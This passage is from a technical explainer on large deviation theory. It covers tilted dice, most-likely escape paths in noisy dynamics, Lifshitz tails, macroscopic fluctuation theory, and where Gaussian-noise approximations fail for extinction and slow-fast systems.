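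*Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (2024) covers stronger interactions, in which particles interact through their overall histogram. The quantity to minimise is then relative entropy plus an interaction term, and the minimiser is unique if that term and the constraints are convex. Without such a condition, fixing the energy and fixing the temperature can give different results, as with the three-state spins.

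### A theorem and a rule of inference

For a fair die, minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising Shannon entropy, −Σ lⱼ ln lⱼ, because the two add up to ln 6. Landsman accordingly treats Shannon entropy as a special case of relative entropy with a uniform reference distribution. The maximum entropy rule of the physicist Edwin Jaynes therefore also gives the tilted die. Under this rule, someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with them.

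The rule and the theorem produce the same six numbers but apply to different situations. The theorem describes 100 throws of a fair die that happened to average 4.5, and the 101st throw still has a one-in-six chance of being a six. Jaynes's rule is for someone who knows only that a die of unknown make averages 4.5 in the long run, and it assigns a probability of 0.347 to a six on the next throw. No theorem guarantees that the die has this frequency, since a die with threes on half its faces and sixes on the other half would also average 4.5.

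The usual argument for the rule is that the distribution with the largest entropy is the least biased representation of what we know. *Gibbs conditioning, atypical consensus and splitting Gibbs measures on random regular graphs* (2026) describes the large deviation argument as more rigorous, but limited in the cases it covers and valid only asymptotically.

In practice, anyone who saw such an average should doubt that the die was fair. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance beforehand that someone had swapped it for a die with the tilted probabilities. That die would reach 450 about half the time, so the odds after seeing the result are more than 300 to 1 in favour of a swap. The prior chance of a swap, about e^(−13.8), is the same however many throws there are, whereas the fair die's chance of producing such an average shrinks by a factor of about e^(0.178) with each throw.

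### Several cheapest ways

Suppose one half of a box, either the left or the right, contains at least 60% of the box's 1,000 gas molecules. The set of allowed splits is not convex, because an equal mixture of a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split is an even split, which is not allowed. Those two uneven splits both minimise the rate function over the set, with a value of 0.0201 per molecule, and by symmetry each accounts for half of the occurrences.

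Given this event, any particular molecule still has a 50% chance of being on the left. Only comparing molecules reveals the imbalance, since two of them are on the same side about 52% of the time. An average over many occurrences would show an even split, although the split is uneven in each one.

Grendar's *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types* extends the conditioning principle to cases with several minimisers. When no symmetry connects the minimisers, their equal rate-function values do not determine how often each one occurs, because the prefactors also matter.

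### Averages that no tilt can reach

A die that averages exactly 6 must show only sixes. No finite k produces this distribution, but it is the limit as k grows. The rate function at 6 is ln 6 per throw, which agrees with the exact probability of throwing n sixes in a row, (1/6)^n.

Tilting can't always produce a given mean. Suppose a quantity x is always at least 1 and has a density proportional to exp(−x)/x³, which gives a mean of 1.35. Tilting with k = 1 cancels the exponential and leaves a density of 2/x³, with a mean of 2. For any larger k, the average of exp(kx) is infinite and the tilted distribution doesn't exist, so tilting can't produce a mean above 2.

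Yu proves that the formula for the rate function remains valid even here, and for a mean of 3 it gives 1.48 per draw. No distribution with this mean has a relative entropy of 1.48, but we can get arbitrarily close by mixing the k = 1 distribution with an ever smaller chance of an ever larger value. So in a sample that averages 3, most draws look as if their mean were 2, and very large values supply the rest of the total. For power-law tails, no positive k works, and a single huge draw can account for almost the whole deviation.

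### Many costlier ways

The least unlikely way for a rare event to happen dominates when n is large. In the 100 throws of the die, the most likely histogram contains 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes. It accounts for only about one in 2,300 of the cases in which the average reaches 4.5, but it still describes a typical case well because most of the probability belongs to similar histograms.

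The limiting result can be badly misleading when the less likely ways for the event to happen look different from the most likely one. Suppose a machine with n parts can fail in one way with probability e^(−0.30n), or in any of a million other ways with probability e^(−0.32n) each. With 100 parts, the million less likely ways together produce about 135,000 failures for every one that happens in the most likely way. The two contributions are equal at about 690 parts, and with 1,000 parts the most likely way accounts for 99.8% of failures. An engineer who applied the limiting result to the machine with 100 parts would expect the wrong kind of failure and would underestimate the overall probability of failure by a factor of about 135,000.

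The less likely ways can still matter in a large system if their number grows exponentially, like exp(sn). Each has a probability of about exp(−0.32n), so together they have a probability of about exp(−(0.32 − s)n), which exceeds the most likely way's exp(−0.30n) whenever s is greater than 0.02. We must then compare groups of ways, adding the logarithm of the number of ways in each group to the log probability of a single way in it.

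## The most likely path to a rare event in noisy dynamics

For the die, the order of the throws made no difference, since any sequence with the right histogram would do. But a system that changes over time, such as a molecule changing shape or a magnet reversing direction, has to follow a route through intermediate states to reach a rare one, usually against forces that push it back. To find the probability of the event, we need to know how probable each possible route is.

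### The cost of a path

Take a particle at position x that drifts with velocity b(x) and also receives many small random kicks:

dx = b(x) dt + √ε dW.

Here W is Brownian motion. Its increments over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, each with variance equal to the length of its interval. The number ε is the noise strength. Without noise, the particle follows ẋ = b(x), where ẋ means dx/dt.

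Yan's *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (2026) derives the cost of any other path in three steps.

1. Suppose the particle moves with velocity v for a short time Δt. The drift supplies a displacement of bΔt, so the noise must supply the remaining (v − b)Δt.
2. The noise's contribution is Gaussian with variance εΔt. The probability density of the required amount is therefore proportional to exp(−(v − b)²Δt/(2ε)).
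3. The kicks in separate intervals are independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral.

The result is

P(path) ≈ exp(−S/ε), with S = ½ ∫ (ẋ − b)² dt.

S is the action of the path. Any single path has probability zero, so "P(path)" means the probability of staying inside a narrow tube around it. Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup wrote down this formula in 1953 for linear forces, and Freidlin and Wentzell later proved it for general ones. The formula is a large deviation principle for whole paths, with speed 1/ε and the action as the rate function. The action is zero only if the path follows the drift at every moment.

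The instanton is the path with the smallest action among all those that produce a given event. If the instanton is unique and the event happens, the probability that the system stayed within any fixed distance of that path approaches one as ε goes to zero, according to Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden's *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (2018). This is the dominant-term argument of the previous section applied to paths.

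The quasi-potential V(x) is the smallest action of any path from a stable state to x, however long the path takes. Reaching x in less time takes more action: with the drift b = −x, the smallest action for going from 0 to 1 is 5.5 in 0.1 units of time, 1.16 in one unit, and 1 when the time is unlimited. If the system has a single stable state, the long-run probability density at x is about exp(−V(x)/ε), so V is the rate function for the particle's position at a random moment.

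### Escape from a double well

Now let b = −U′, where U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. This potential has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, separated by a hill at x = 0 that is 1/4 higher than the valley floors. Without noise, the particle rolls into one of the valleys and stays there.

To find the cheapest way from −1 to the top of the hill, rewrite the integrand of the action:

½(ẋ + U′)² = ½(ẋ − U′)² + 2U′ẋ.

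The last term is the rate of change of 2U along the path, so it integrates to 2[U(0) − U(−1)] = 0.5 for every path to the top. The other term on the right is never negative, and it vanishes when ẋ = U′. The most likely path to the top is therefore the noise-free descent run in reverse, at the same speed. Going down the far side adds nothing to the integral, so the total is 0.5, twice the height of the barrier.

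The mean time to escape grows like exp(0.5/ε), which is about 22,000 for ε = 0.05 and 490 million for ε = 0.025. The particle's starting point in the valley hardly matters, because it sinks to the bottom long before it escapes. Yan points out that, for the same reason, the waiting time is approximately exponentially distributed, so a particle that has already waited 20,000 units of time is no closer to escaping. The crossing itself usually takes fewer than ten units when ε = 0.05.

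Chemists know this result as the Arrhenius law, in which the rate of a reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. For thermal noise with the friction coefficient set to one, ε equals 2kT, so 2ΔU/ε becomes ΔU/kT.

In 1940, Hendrik Kramers calculated the factor in front of the exponential. In the present notation, his formula for the mean time to reach the other valley is

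τ ≈ 2π/√(U″(−1) |U″(0)|) × exp(2ΔU/ε).

A narrower valley or a sharper hilltop shortens the wait. The curvatures here are 2 and −1, so the prefactor is 4.4 and the mean time for ε = 0.05 is about 98,000, while the exact value is about 4% higher. *Analysis and simulation of rare events for SPDE* (2014) explains that calculating such a prefactor requires tools from potential theory as well as the action.

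### When the way out is not the way back

In the double well, the climb reverses the descent because the system has detailed balance, meaning that in the long run each movement happens as often as its reverse. Systems in thermal equilibrium have this property, but systems driven by an outside source of energy usually don't.

Consider a particle in a plane whose drift pulls it towards the origin and carries it anticlockwise around the origin. Without noise, the particle spirals inwards. To move the particle far from the origin, the noise must overcome the inward pull, but opposing the rotation as well would make the path less likely without moving the particle any farther out. The most likely path out is therefore an anticlockwise spiral, whereas the inward path run in reverse would be a clockwise one.

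If the noise is equally strong in all directions and V is smooth, the drift can be written as b = −½∇V + F, where F is perpendicular to the gradient ∇V. The system relaxes along −½∇V + F and escapes along +½∇V + F. Only the gradient part changes sign, so the two routes are time reversals of each other only if F vanishes along them. For the spiral with an inward pull equal to the distance from the origin, V is the square of that distance at any rotation speed, so a record of where the particle spends its time would not reveal the rotation.

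Robert Maier and Daniel Stein studied a model with two valleys in a plane and a parameter β that controls how far the forces depart from those of a potential. The forces on the straight line between the valleys are the same for every β, so the action of crossing along it is always 0.5 in the units used above. Yan computed the most likely paths numerically. Up to β = 3, the straight line is the most likely path in both directions, even though the system lacks detailed balance for any β above zero. Beyond 3, the most likely path leaves the line on the way up and returns to it at the pass. Studying the motion only along the line would then overestimate the action needed to escape and predict the wrong path.

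A common early warning sign in an ecosystem or a climate model is slow recovery from small disturbances, which can indicate that a stable state is about to disappear. But it is a poor guide to the chance that noise will push the system out of a state that remains stable. Near x = −1, the double well looks like the parabola (x + 1)², which has a height of 1 at the hilltop. An observer who extrapolated from small fluctuations would therefore put the barrier at 1 instead of 1/4, and for ε = 0.05 would predict an escape time of about exp(40), or 2 × 10¹⁷, instead of exp(10).

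The rate of recovery can even rank the robustness of two states in the wrong order. Yan simulated a model of a resource and its consumers, such as plankton and the animals that graze on it, with two stable states. Small disturbances die away at a rate of 0.093 in one state and 0.047 in the other, so the first looks about twice as robust. Yet the simulated system spent more than 64% of its time near the second. Yan acknowledges that the noise was too strong for the weak-noise theory to apply exactly, so the time spent near each state indicates which one is harder to leave, but not by how much.

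With three or more stable states, the escape barriers alone don't determine where the system spends most of its time. Yan gives an example with three states on a circle in which the system does not mostly occupy the state with the highest escape barrier, because that state is also hard to reach from the other two.

### Computing the path

For most systems, the instanton has to be found numerically. The direct approach is to replace the path with a chain of points, approximate the action by a sum over the links between them, and move the points until the sum stops falling. *Ritz method for transition paths and quasipotentials of rare diffusive events* (2020) traces this approach to Weinan E, Weiqing Ren and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, and replaces the chain with a combination of smooth functions.

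The direct approach has trouble with time. The drift vanishes at a stable state, so the cheapest path leaves it infinitely slowly, and most of the points in the chain end up crowded near the two ends. The geometric minimum action method removes time from the problem. For any velocity,

½|ẋ − b|² ≥ |ẋ||b| − ẋ·b,

with equality when the speed |ẋ| equals |b|. The cheapest way to travel along a given curve is therefore to move at the speed of the drift, whatever its direction, and the cost becomes

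S = ∫ (|b||dx| − b·dx),

which depends only on the shape of the curve. In the double well, the integrand is 2|b||dx| on the way up, where the motion opposes the drift, and zero on the way down. This gives 0.5 again.

Another approach, which Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden also describe, borrows the equations of classical mechanics. If θ(t) is the push that the noise supplies at time t, the instanton satisfies

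ẋ = b(x) + θ and θ̇ = −(∇b)ᵀθ,

where ∇b is the matrix of derivatives of the drift. The main difficulty is to find a solution that satisfies the conditions at both ends of the path.

Methods that adjust one path at a time can settle on a path that has lower action than its neighbours but not the lowest action overall. Grid methods avoid this by computing V everywhere, working outwards from the stable state. But a grid with 100 points along each axis has a million points in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, so Yan considers grid methods practical only in two or three dimensions. Work on faster methods continues. *An Efficient Laguerre Minimum Action Method for Computing Quasi-Potentials* (2026) explains that V is hard to compute when the drift is not the gradient of a potential, because V then depends on the entire path of least action.

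### An experiment with 6,500 switches

Chan, Dykman and Stambaugh (2008), in *Switching path distribution in multi-dimensional systems*, compared a predicted path with observed ones in a silicon plate 200 micrometres square and 3.5 micrometres thick. The plate hung from two thin rods that let it twist back and forth, and an alternating voltage at almost twice its natural frequency kept it vibrating. Driven this way, the plate has two stable vibrations with the same amplitude, half a cycle apart.

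The experimenters added a random voltage, which occasionally made the plate switch from one vibration to the other. They tuned the noise so that the plate stayed in each state for about ten seconds on average, whereas it took about one second to settle after a disturbance. Every two milliseconds, they recorded two numbers that together describe the amplitude and phase of the vibration, so a switch appears as a curve in a plane.

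The experimenters collected more than 6,500 switches from one state to the other. The curves all differed, but they lay within a narrow tube. The centre of the tube matched the most probable path from the theory, which spirals out of one state and into the other. The average speed along the tube also matched the theory, except very close to the saddle point between the states, where random motion dominates. The theoretical curve had no adjustable parameters, because the experimenters had measured the damping, the natural frequency and the other constants without the added noise.

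The comparison left out the regions closest to the two stable states, where successive turns of the spiral overlap. It tested the path rather than very small probabilities, since the plate switched about every ten seconds. The noise was only moderately weak, which makes the agreement more impressive in one respect, because the theory describes the limit of weak noise.

The plate is a driven system, and its escape path differed from the path it takes when it settles from the saddle point back to the same state. The escape path also differed from the one obtained by reversing the sign of the friction, which would correctly predict escape in thermal equilibrium. According to Chan and colleagues, no earlier experiment had shown this asymmetry in switching.

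The theory is much harder to test in the atmosphere. Galfi, Lucarini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Applications of large deviation theory in geophysical fluid dynamics and climate science* that the most extreme heatwaves at a given place should nearly all arise from the same large-scale weather pattern. They cite evidence that the 2010 Russian heatwave was typical in this sense, but one event is a weak test compared with 6,500 switches.

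### Rare regions in frozen disorder

The randomness can also be in space. In a solid with impurities, the atoms are fixed, but their arrangement varies randomly from place to place. An electron may be in a region where the arrangement is unusual, and physicists use the same reasoning to find the most likely arrangement that would produce a given effect. They call this the optimal fluctuation method.

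Suppose impurities with average density ρ are scattered at random and each repels the electron. How many states have an energy below some small value E?

1. Confining an electron to a region of width R gives it a kinetic energy proportional to 1/R². An energy below E therefore requires a region whose width is at least proportional to 1/√E.
2. In d dimensions, the volume of this region is proportional to E^(−d/2), and it must contain almost no impurities.
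3. The probability that a region of volume v contains no impurities is exp(−ρv).

The number of states per unit volume with energy below E is therefore about

N(E) ≈ exp(−CρE^(−d/2)),

where C is a constant. This is a Lifshitz tail, after the physicist Ilya Lifshitz, who predicted it. The cheapest region is a ball, because a ball has the lowest energy of any shape with the same volume. *A survey of rigorous results on random Schroedinger operators for amorphous solids* gives the constant as C = (κ/2)^(d/2), where κ is about 25.6 in three dimensions, in units where Planck's reduced constant and the electron's mass are both 1.

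In a perfect three-dimensional crystal, halving the energy (measured from the lowest possible value) divides the number of states by 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. With random impurities, the leading factor in the number of states is exponential, and halving the energy multiplies its exponent by 2.8. If this factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, at one energy, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ at half that energy. A coarse description that replaced the impurities with their average repulsion would miss these states, because it would raise every energy by the same amount and leave no states near zero.

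Donsker and Varadhan gave the first proof of Lifshitz's formula, according to *The Integrated Density of States for Random Schroedinger Operators*. They worked with a related problem, the probability that a particle wandering at random among traps survives until a late time t. A larger empty region keeps the particle safe for longer but is less likely to exist. In d dimensions, a region of volume v is empty with probability exp(−ρv), where ρ is the density of traps, and the probability that the particle stays inside it until time t decays exponentially in t/v^(2/d). The product of these probabilities is largest when v is proportional to t^(d/(d+2)), so in three dimensions the survival probability decays like exp(−ct^(3/5)). This is slower than the exponential decay in t that would occur if every region had the average density of traps.

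The exponent in N(E) also depends on the range of the impurities' repulsion. In three dimensions, if the repulsion falls off more slowly than the inverse fifth power of distance, distant impurities contribute more to the energy than confinement does. For an inverse fourth power, the exponent contains E⁻³ instead of E^(−3/2).

An electron in a frozen random potential gives a direct link between disorder and escape over a barrier. In one dimension, let the potential be white noise of strength σ, which has no lower limit, and count the states with energy below −k². For large k, the logarithm of their number per unit length is about −8k³/(3σ). *Impurity models and products of random matrices* (2016) derives this from the Arrhenius formula. Let z be the slope of the electron's wave function divided by its value. Along the line, z changes exactly as the position of a noisy particle behind a barrier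 of height 4k³/3 changes in time, and each escape corresponds to one state. The average distance between escapes grows as exp(2 × barrier/σ), as in the double well. The noise along the most likely escape path is the potential well that traps the electron, with a depth of 2k²/cosh²(kx) at a distance x from its centre.

### When the noise is not weak enough

Two calculations can give the same exponent but different prefactors. *Instanton Calculus of Lifshitz Tails* (2012) reports such a case for electrons in a Gaussian random potential, where the prefactors depend differently on the energy.

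The quadratic action also assumes Gaussian kicks. Chemical reactions, like births and deaths in a population, happen in discrete jumps, whose counts often follow a Poisson distribution. Suppose 100 reactions are expected in some interval. To leading order, the probability of at least 200 is exp(−38.6) under the Poisson distribution, about 90,000 times larger than the exp(−50) given by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The theory has a different action for such systems, and using the Gaussian one underestimates the probability of fast excursions.

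Symmetry can give many paths the same minimum action. For example, a particle at the centre of a round crater can escape in any direction with the same action, so the instanton is a family of paths. The prefactor must then include the size of this family.

As with the machine's ways of failing, a route with a higher action can carry most of the crossings if many more paths run close to it. Suppose a valley has two passes with actions of 0.5 and 0.6, and the pass with the higher action is 20 times as wide. If the passes are otherwise alike, the wide one gets 20 exp(−0.1/ε) times as many crossings as the narrow one.

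| Noise strength ε | Share of crossings through the wide, costlier pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |

The instanton goes through the narrow pass at every noise strength, but it describes most crossings only when ε is below about 0.033. This kind of competition occurs in real models. Yan cites work by Rolland (2024) on a fluid between two plates that slide past each other. The flow can change between smooth and turbulent, and the rare transitions Rolland observed did not follow the instanton.

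## When coarse equations predict rare fluctuations and when they fail

The most likely path to a rare fluctuation depends on a system's drift and on the noise that can push the system against that drift. The equation for heat flow along a metal rod gives only the drift, so we can't use it to calculate how often the current will be twice its usual value. For a large class of systems like the rod, adding one function that describes the noise is enough to predict fluctuations of any size. In other systems, adding noise of the right strength to the averaged equation still gives probabilities that are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

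### Macroscopic fluctuation theory

Suppose particles hop at random along a line of L sites between two reservoirs, which hold the density at ρ₁ on the left and ρ₂ on the right. Let ρ(x, t) be the local density and J(x, t) the current. We measure x in units of L, and t in units of L², which is roughly the time a particle needs to diffuse along the line. Since no particles appear or vanish inside the line, ∂ρ/∂t = −∂J/∂x. On average, the current follows Fick's law,

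J = −D(ρ) ∂ρ/∂x,

where D is the diffusivity. These two equations together give the diffusion equation, which describes how the expected density changes.

Macroscopic fluctuation theory, which Bertini, De Sole and colleagues (2014) review in a paper of the same name, adds a second function of the density, the mobility σ(ρ). *Tracer and current fluctuations in driven diffusive systems* (2024) describes two ways to measure it. One is to apply a weak force to the particles, which produces a current proportional to σ. The other is to measure the current's fluctuations when both reservoirs have the same density, because σ also sets their size. At equilibrium, σ = 2D/f″(ρ), so the mobility can be calculated from the diffusivity D and the free energy per site f.

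Derrida (2025), in *Lecture notes on large deviations in non-equilibrium diffusive systems*, gives the physical argument for the cost of a fluctuation:

1. Divide the line into stretches that contain many sites but are short compared with L. Even if the density profile of the whole line is very unusual, the density barely changes within one stretch, so each stretch is close to equilibrium.
2. Near equilibrium, the current in a stretch is −D ∂ρ/∂x plus Gaussian noise with strength σ/L.
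3. The noise is independent in different stretches and at different times, so the exponents add, as they did for the noisy particle.

The probability of a whole history of densities and currents is therefore

P(ρ, J) ≈ exp(−L ∫∫ (J + D ∂ρ/∂x)²/(2σ) dx dt).

The double integral is an action, with the current in place of the particle's velocity. We find the rate of a rare profile or a rare total current by minimising the integral over all histories that produce that profile or current.

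Gaussian noise is enough here because a large deviation of the whole line requires only a tiny bias in each hop. If a force spread along the line changes the odds of moving right by a fixed factor over L sites, it changes the odds of each hop by an amount of order 1/L. The terms that distinguish hopping from Gaussian noise are of higher order in this bias and disappear as L grows. Derrida checks this for non-interacting particles by calculating the same generating function from the hopping rules and from the formula above. The two results agree if D = 1 and σ = 2ρ.

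### Three models with the same diffusion equation

In the symmetric simple exclusion process, each site holds at most one particle, and a particle hops to each neighbouring site at rate 1 if that site is empty. Let nᵢ be 1 if site i is occupied and 0 otherwise. The average current from site i to the next is the average of

nᵢ(1 − nᵢ₊₁) − nᵢ₊₁(1 − nᵢ) = nᵢ − nᵢ₊₁.

The products cancel, so the average current is the same as for particles that don't interact, and D = 1 in both models. The exclusion rule does change the mobility σ, from 2ρ to 2ρ(1 − ρ), because a particle can hop only to an empty neighboring site.

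A third model, by Claude Kipnis, Carlo Marchioro and Errico Presutti, describes energy instead of particles. Neighbouring sites repeatedly pool their energy and divide it at random. This model also has D = 1, but σ = 2ρ². With ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, all three models have the same straight-line average profile and the same average current, 1/L, but their fluctuations differ.

| Model | D | σ | Variance of total current ÷ its mean | Correlation between distant sites |
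|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent particles | 1 | 2ρ | 1 | None |
| Exclusion process | 1 | 2ρ(1 − ρ) | 1/3 | Negative |
| Energy sharing | 1 | 2ρ² | 2/3 | Positive |

The differences are much larger for rare currents. For a current of twice its usual value over a long time, Derrida's formulas give a rate, per particle expected to cross, of 0.386 for independent particles and 1.306 for the exclusion process. Over a time in which 1,000 particles are expected to cross, the leading estimates of the probability are about 10⁻¹⁶⁸ and 10⁻⁵⁶⁷. The diffusion equation, which is identical in the two models, does not determine either probability.

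The theory also predicts how the current's distribution departs from a Gaussian. A Gaussian with the exclusion process's variance would give a rate of 1.5 for a doubled current, which is too high. The actual rate is lower because the line changes its density profile to carry the extra current. More of the line has a density near 1/2, where σ is largest and a given departure from Fick's law adds least to the rate.

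The correlations in the last column are only of order 1/L for any two sites, but they add up over about L²/2 pairs. In the exclusion process between a full and an empty reservoir, they halve the variance of the total number of particles, from L/6 to L/12. They also change the probabilities of rare profiles. For example, with reservoir densities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rate for a completely empty line would be 0.831 per site if every site were independent with its usual average density. The exact formula gives 1.010, which makes an empty line of 100 sites about 60 million times less likely. The rate function links the densities at distant points, even though the D and σ that produce it are local functions.

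A rare current can also require a profile that changes with time. In the energy-sharing model on a ring, a uniform profile is the most likely way to carry a small current. Derrida's stability condition implies that it cannot be the most likely when the current exceeds 2π times the average energy density, in the units above, because a travelling wave is then more likely. This instability never occurs in the exclusion process.

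*A shortcut through the macroscopic fluctuation theory* (2025) describes the theory's main attraction as treating many systems in the same way, using only two coefficients. But the equations for the optimal history are nonlinear, and Derrida notes that researchers have solved them in only a limited number of cases. The theory also requires Fick's law or, for heat, Fourier's law. Some systems violate these laws, such as a chain of masses joined by perfect springs, where the heat current does not fall as the chain gets longer.

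### Extinction and the shape of the noise

Suppose an infection spreads in a population of N people. Each of the n infected people infects others at rate R(1 − n/N), recovers at rate 1, and can then be infected again. If R is above 1, the averaged equation has a stable state with a fraction 1 − 1/R infected, and the infection persists forever. In the random model, a chance run of recoveries eventually ends it. We want to predict the average time until that happens.

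A common approximation replaces the individual infections and recoveries with a smooth drift plus Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The probability density then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation. In *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, Doering, Sargsyan and Sander compared this approximation with an exact formula for the extinction time.

We can see where the exponents come from by tracking the number of infected people as it falls to zero. Let r = R(1 − n/N) be the ratio of infections to recoveries when n people are infected.

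- In the exact model, if r stayed constant, the chance of ever falling one level lower would be 1/r. To reach zero, the infection must fall through every level, so the probabilities multiply, and each level adds ln r to the cost.
- With Gaussian noise, the chance of falling one level is exp(−2(r − 1)/(r + 1)), so each level adds 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

The two costs are almost equal when r is close to 1. At r = 5, however, they are 1.609 and 1.333. Adding up the levels between zero and the usual number infected gives an extinction time that grows like exp(cN), where

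c = ln R − 1 + 1/R (exact),

c = 2[R − 1 − 2 ln((R + 1)/2)]/R (Fokker–Planck).

The last two columns of the table show how many times too short the Fokker–Planck extinction time is, according to the exponents alone.

| R | Usual share infected | Exact c | Fokker–Planck c | Error factor, N = 100 | Error factor, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.0721 | 0.0716 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1931 | 0.1891 | 1.5 | 59 |
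| 3 | 67% | 0.4319 | 0.4091 | 9.8 | 8 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 80% | 0.8094 | 0.7211 | 6,900 | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Including the prefactors reduces the error for R = 5 and N = 100 to a factor of about 5,100. A larger population makes Gaussian noise more accurate for ordinary fluctuations but less accurate for extinction, because N multiplies any error in the exponent per person.

Doering and colleagues conclude that the approximation gives the right extinction time only when R is just above the threshold of 1, where the usual number infected is much smaller than N. Earlier researchers thought they had confirmed the approximation because their simulations of a similar ecological model agreed with the Fokker–Planck result, but all of the simulated cases were close to the threshold.

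The drift and variance don't determine the probability of a rare fluctuation, because processes with different jumps can share both. A random walk that goes up by 1 at rate 5 and down by 1 at rate 1, as the infection does near extinction when R = 5, has drift 4 and variance 6 per unit time. A walk that goes up by 1 at rate 14/3 and down by 2 at rate 1/3 has the same drift and variance. The chance of ever falling by m levels shrinks like 5⁻ᵐ in the first walk and about 3.27⁻ᵐ in the second, while Gaussian noise gives 3.79⁻ᵐ for both. The Gaussian approximation therefore overestimates the risk of extinction when people recover one at a time, and would underestimate it if they recovered in pairs.

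Doering and colleagues show that changing the drift and noise strength can make the approximation match the exact exponent and the distribution of the number infected before extinction. But the prefactor of the extinction time is then wrong, so no diffusion equation of this kind gets all three right except near the threshold.

We can find the exact exponent without tracking every individual, using only the fraction infected and the rates of infection and recovery at each fraction. *Threatening excursions in large population quasi-stationary birth and death systems* (2026) shows that, for a class of models with one population, the large deviation cost of reaching extinction gives the exact exponent of the extinction rate. That cost comes from an action for jumps, which the Fokker–Planck equation replaces with a quadratic action.

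### Fast variables with a lopsided effect

Many systems combine slow variables with fast ones, such as climate with weather. If the fast variables settle down before the slow ones change much, we can replace their effect with its average. *A large deviation principle for Markovian slow-fast systems* (2020) calls this approximation the averaging principle. It is accurate over ordinary lengths of time but breaks down over exponentially long ones, when rare transitions occur between states that are permanently stable under the averaged equation. Kifer studies these transitions in *Large Deviations and Adiabatic Transitions for Dynamical Systems and Markov Processes* (2007).

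An obvious improvement is to add Gaussian noise to the averaged equation, with a strength that matches the small fluctuations. Whether this also works for large excursions depends on how the fast variables act on the slow one. The exact calculation has three steps:

1. Hold the slow variable at a fixed value x and let the fast variables run for a long time. Calculate the scaled cumulant generating function of the push that they give to the slow variable.
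2. Take its Legendre–Fenchel transform, which gives the cost per unit time of moving the slow variable at any chosen velocity.
3. Add up this cost along a path and minimise over paths.

Using the averaged equation with Gaussian noise is equivalent to keeping only the first two terms of the generating function in step 1, the mean and the variance.

Bouchet, Grafke and colleagues (2015), in *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems*, work through a model in which the fast variable enters as a square. In its simplest version, with one fast variable Y,

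dX/dt = Y² − X, dY = −γ(X)Y dt/α + √(3/α) dW,

where α is small, so that Y changes much faster than X. With X held at x, the average of Y² is 3/(2γ(x)). The averaged equation is therefore dX/dt = 3/(2γ(X)) − X. For γ(x) = x⁴/10 − x² + 3, it has stable states near 0.56 and 2.46, with an unstable point near 1.77 between them.

To move X against its average drift, Y² must stay above or below its usual average for a while. Suppose it averages c times the usual value. Over a time T, the probability of this is about exp(−wT/α), and the formulas of Bouchet and colleagues give

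w = γ(c − 1)²/(4c) (exact),

w = γ(c − 1)²/4 (Gaussian).

The exact rate function is the Gaussian one divided by c. It is therefore half the Gaussian value when the average of Y² doubles, and twice the Gaussian value when the average halves. This asymmetry arises because a square can be very large but never negative.

Climbing from the lower state requires an unusually large Y², so the Gaussian version makes this transition look too rare. Bouchet and colleagues report a Gaussian barrier almost twice as high as the true one. Integrating their formulas from the lower state to the unstable point gives 0.795 for the Gaussian barrier and 0.455 for the true one. For α = 0.02, the estimated waiting time is about exp(39.7) with Gaussian noise and exp(22.7) in the exact calculation, a factor of 24 million. The return transition requires an unusually small Y², and its Gaussian barrier is too low, at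 0.025 instead of 0.039. Because the two errors have opposite signs, no single adjustment to the noise strength could correct both.

Near the two stable states, the exact and Gaussian calculations agree, so observing only small fluctuations would not reveal the problem. Bouchet and colleagues found that, in a version of the model with two slow variables, the Gaussian approximation also predicts the wrong path between the states.

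The Gaussian approximation is exact when the fast variables are Gaussian and push the slow one in proportion to their values rather than their squares. The total push is then Gaussian too, so its mean and variance determine the whole generating function. This holds even when we want to know how often the slow variable moves between several stable states. *Large deviations for slow-fast stochastic partial differential equations* (Wang, 2010) obtains a similar result for a class of systems that vary in space as well as time, where the averaged equation plus small Gaussian noise has exactly the right rate function. So a wide separation of time scales does not by itself determine whether Gaussian noise is adequate.

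The distinction could matter for climate models, since Galfi and colleagues trace the use of large deviations in climate science to a research programme that represents fast weather as noise acting on a slow climate. A model could reproduce the average climate and its everyday variability but still give the wrong probability for a transition to another state.

### When rare cases determine the average

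A coarse description can also go wrong because the average it keeps is not typical. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor per step is 1.05, so the mean after 100 steps is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. A typical run has 50 steps of each kind and ends at 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. An equation for the mean would show growth of 5% per step, although about 86% of runs end below their starting value.

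As with the gambler whose stake tripled with each head, rare runs supply most of the mean. The largest contribution comes from runs with about 71 increases. Runs with 71 or more increases have a probability of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, but they supply more than half of the mean. Runs with 65 or fewer supply about a tenth of it. An average of 1,000 simulated runs would usually be far too small, because only about one run in 1,100 has more than 65 increases.

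The problem gets much worse with longer runs. The runs that dominate the mean have increases in 5/7 of their steps, and the probability of these runs falls exponentially at a rate of 0.095 per step. After 1,000 steps, we would need more than 10⁴¹ runs to expect even one such run.

The same problem arises in materials with frozen disorder, where each sample has its own random arrangement of impurities. Let Z be a sample's partition function. The quenched average is the average of ln Z, which in a large system normally describes a typical sample. The annealed average is the logarithm of the average of Z. It is easier to calculate, but rare samples can dominate it. The annealed average is never smaller than the quenched average, because the logarithm is concave.

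If Z is the final value of the multiplied quantity, the quenched average is −0.053 per step and the annealed average is +0.049. The quenched value applies to one run or any modest number of runs, while the annealed value applies to the total over an enormous number of runs. The survival probability of a particle among traps, from the previous section, is an annealed average because it is taken over all arrangements of the traps.

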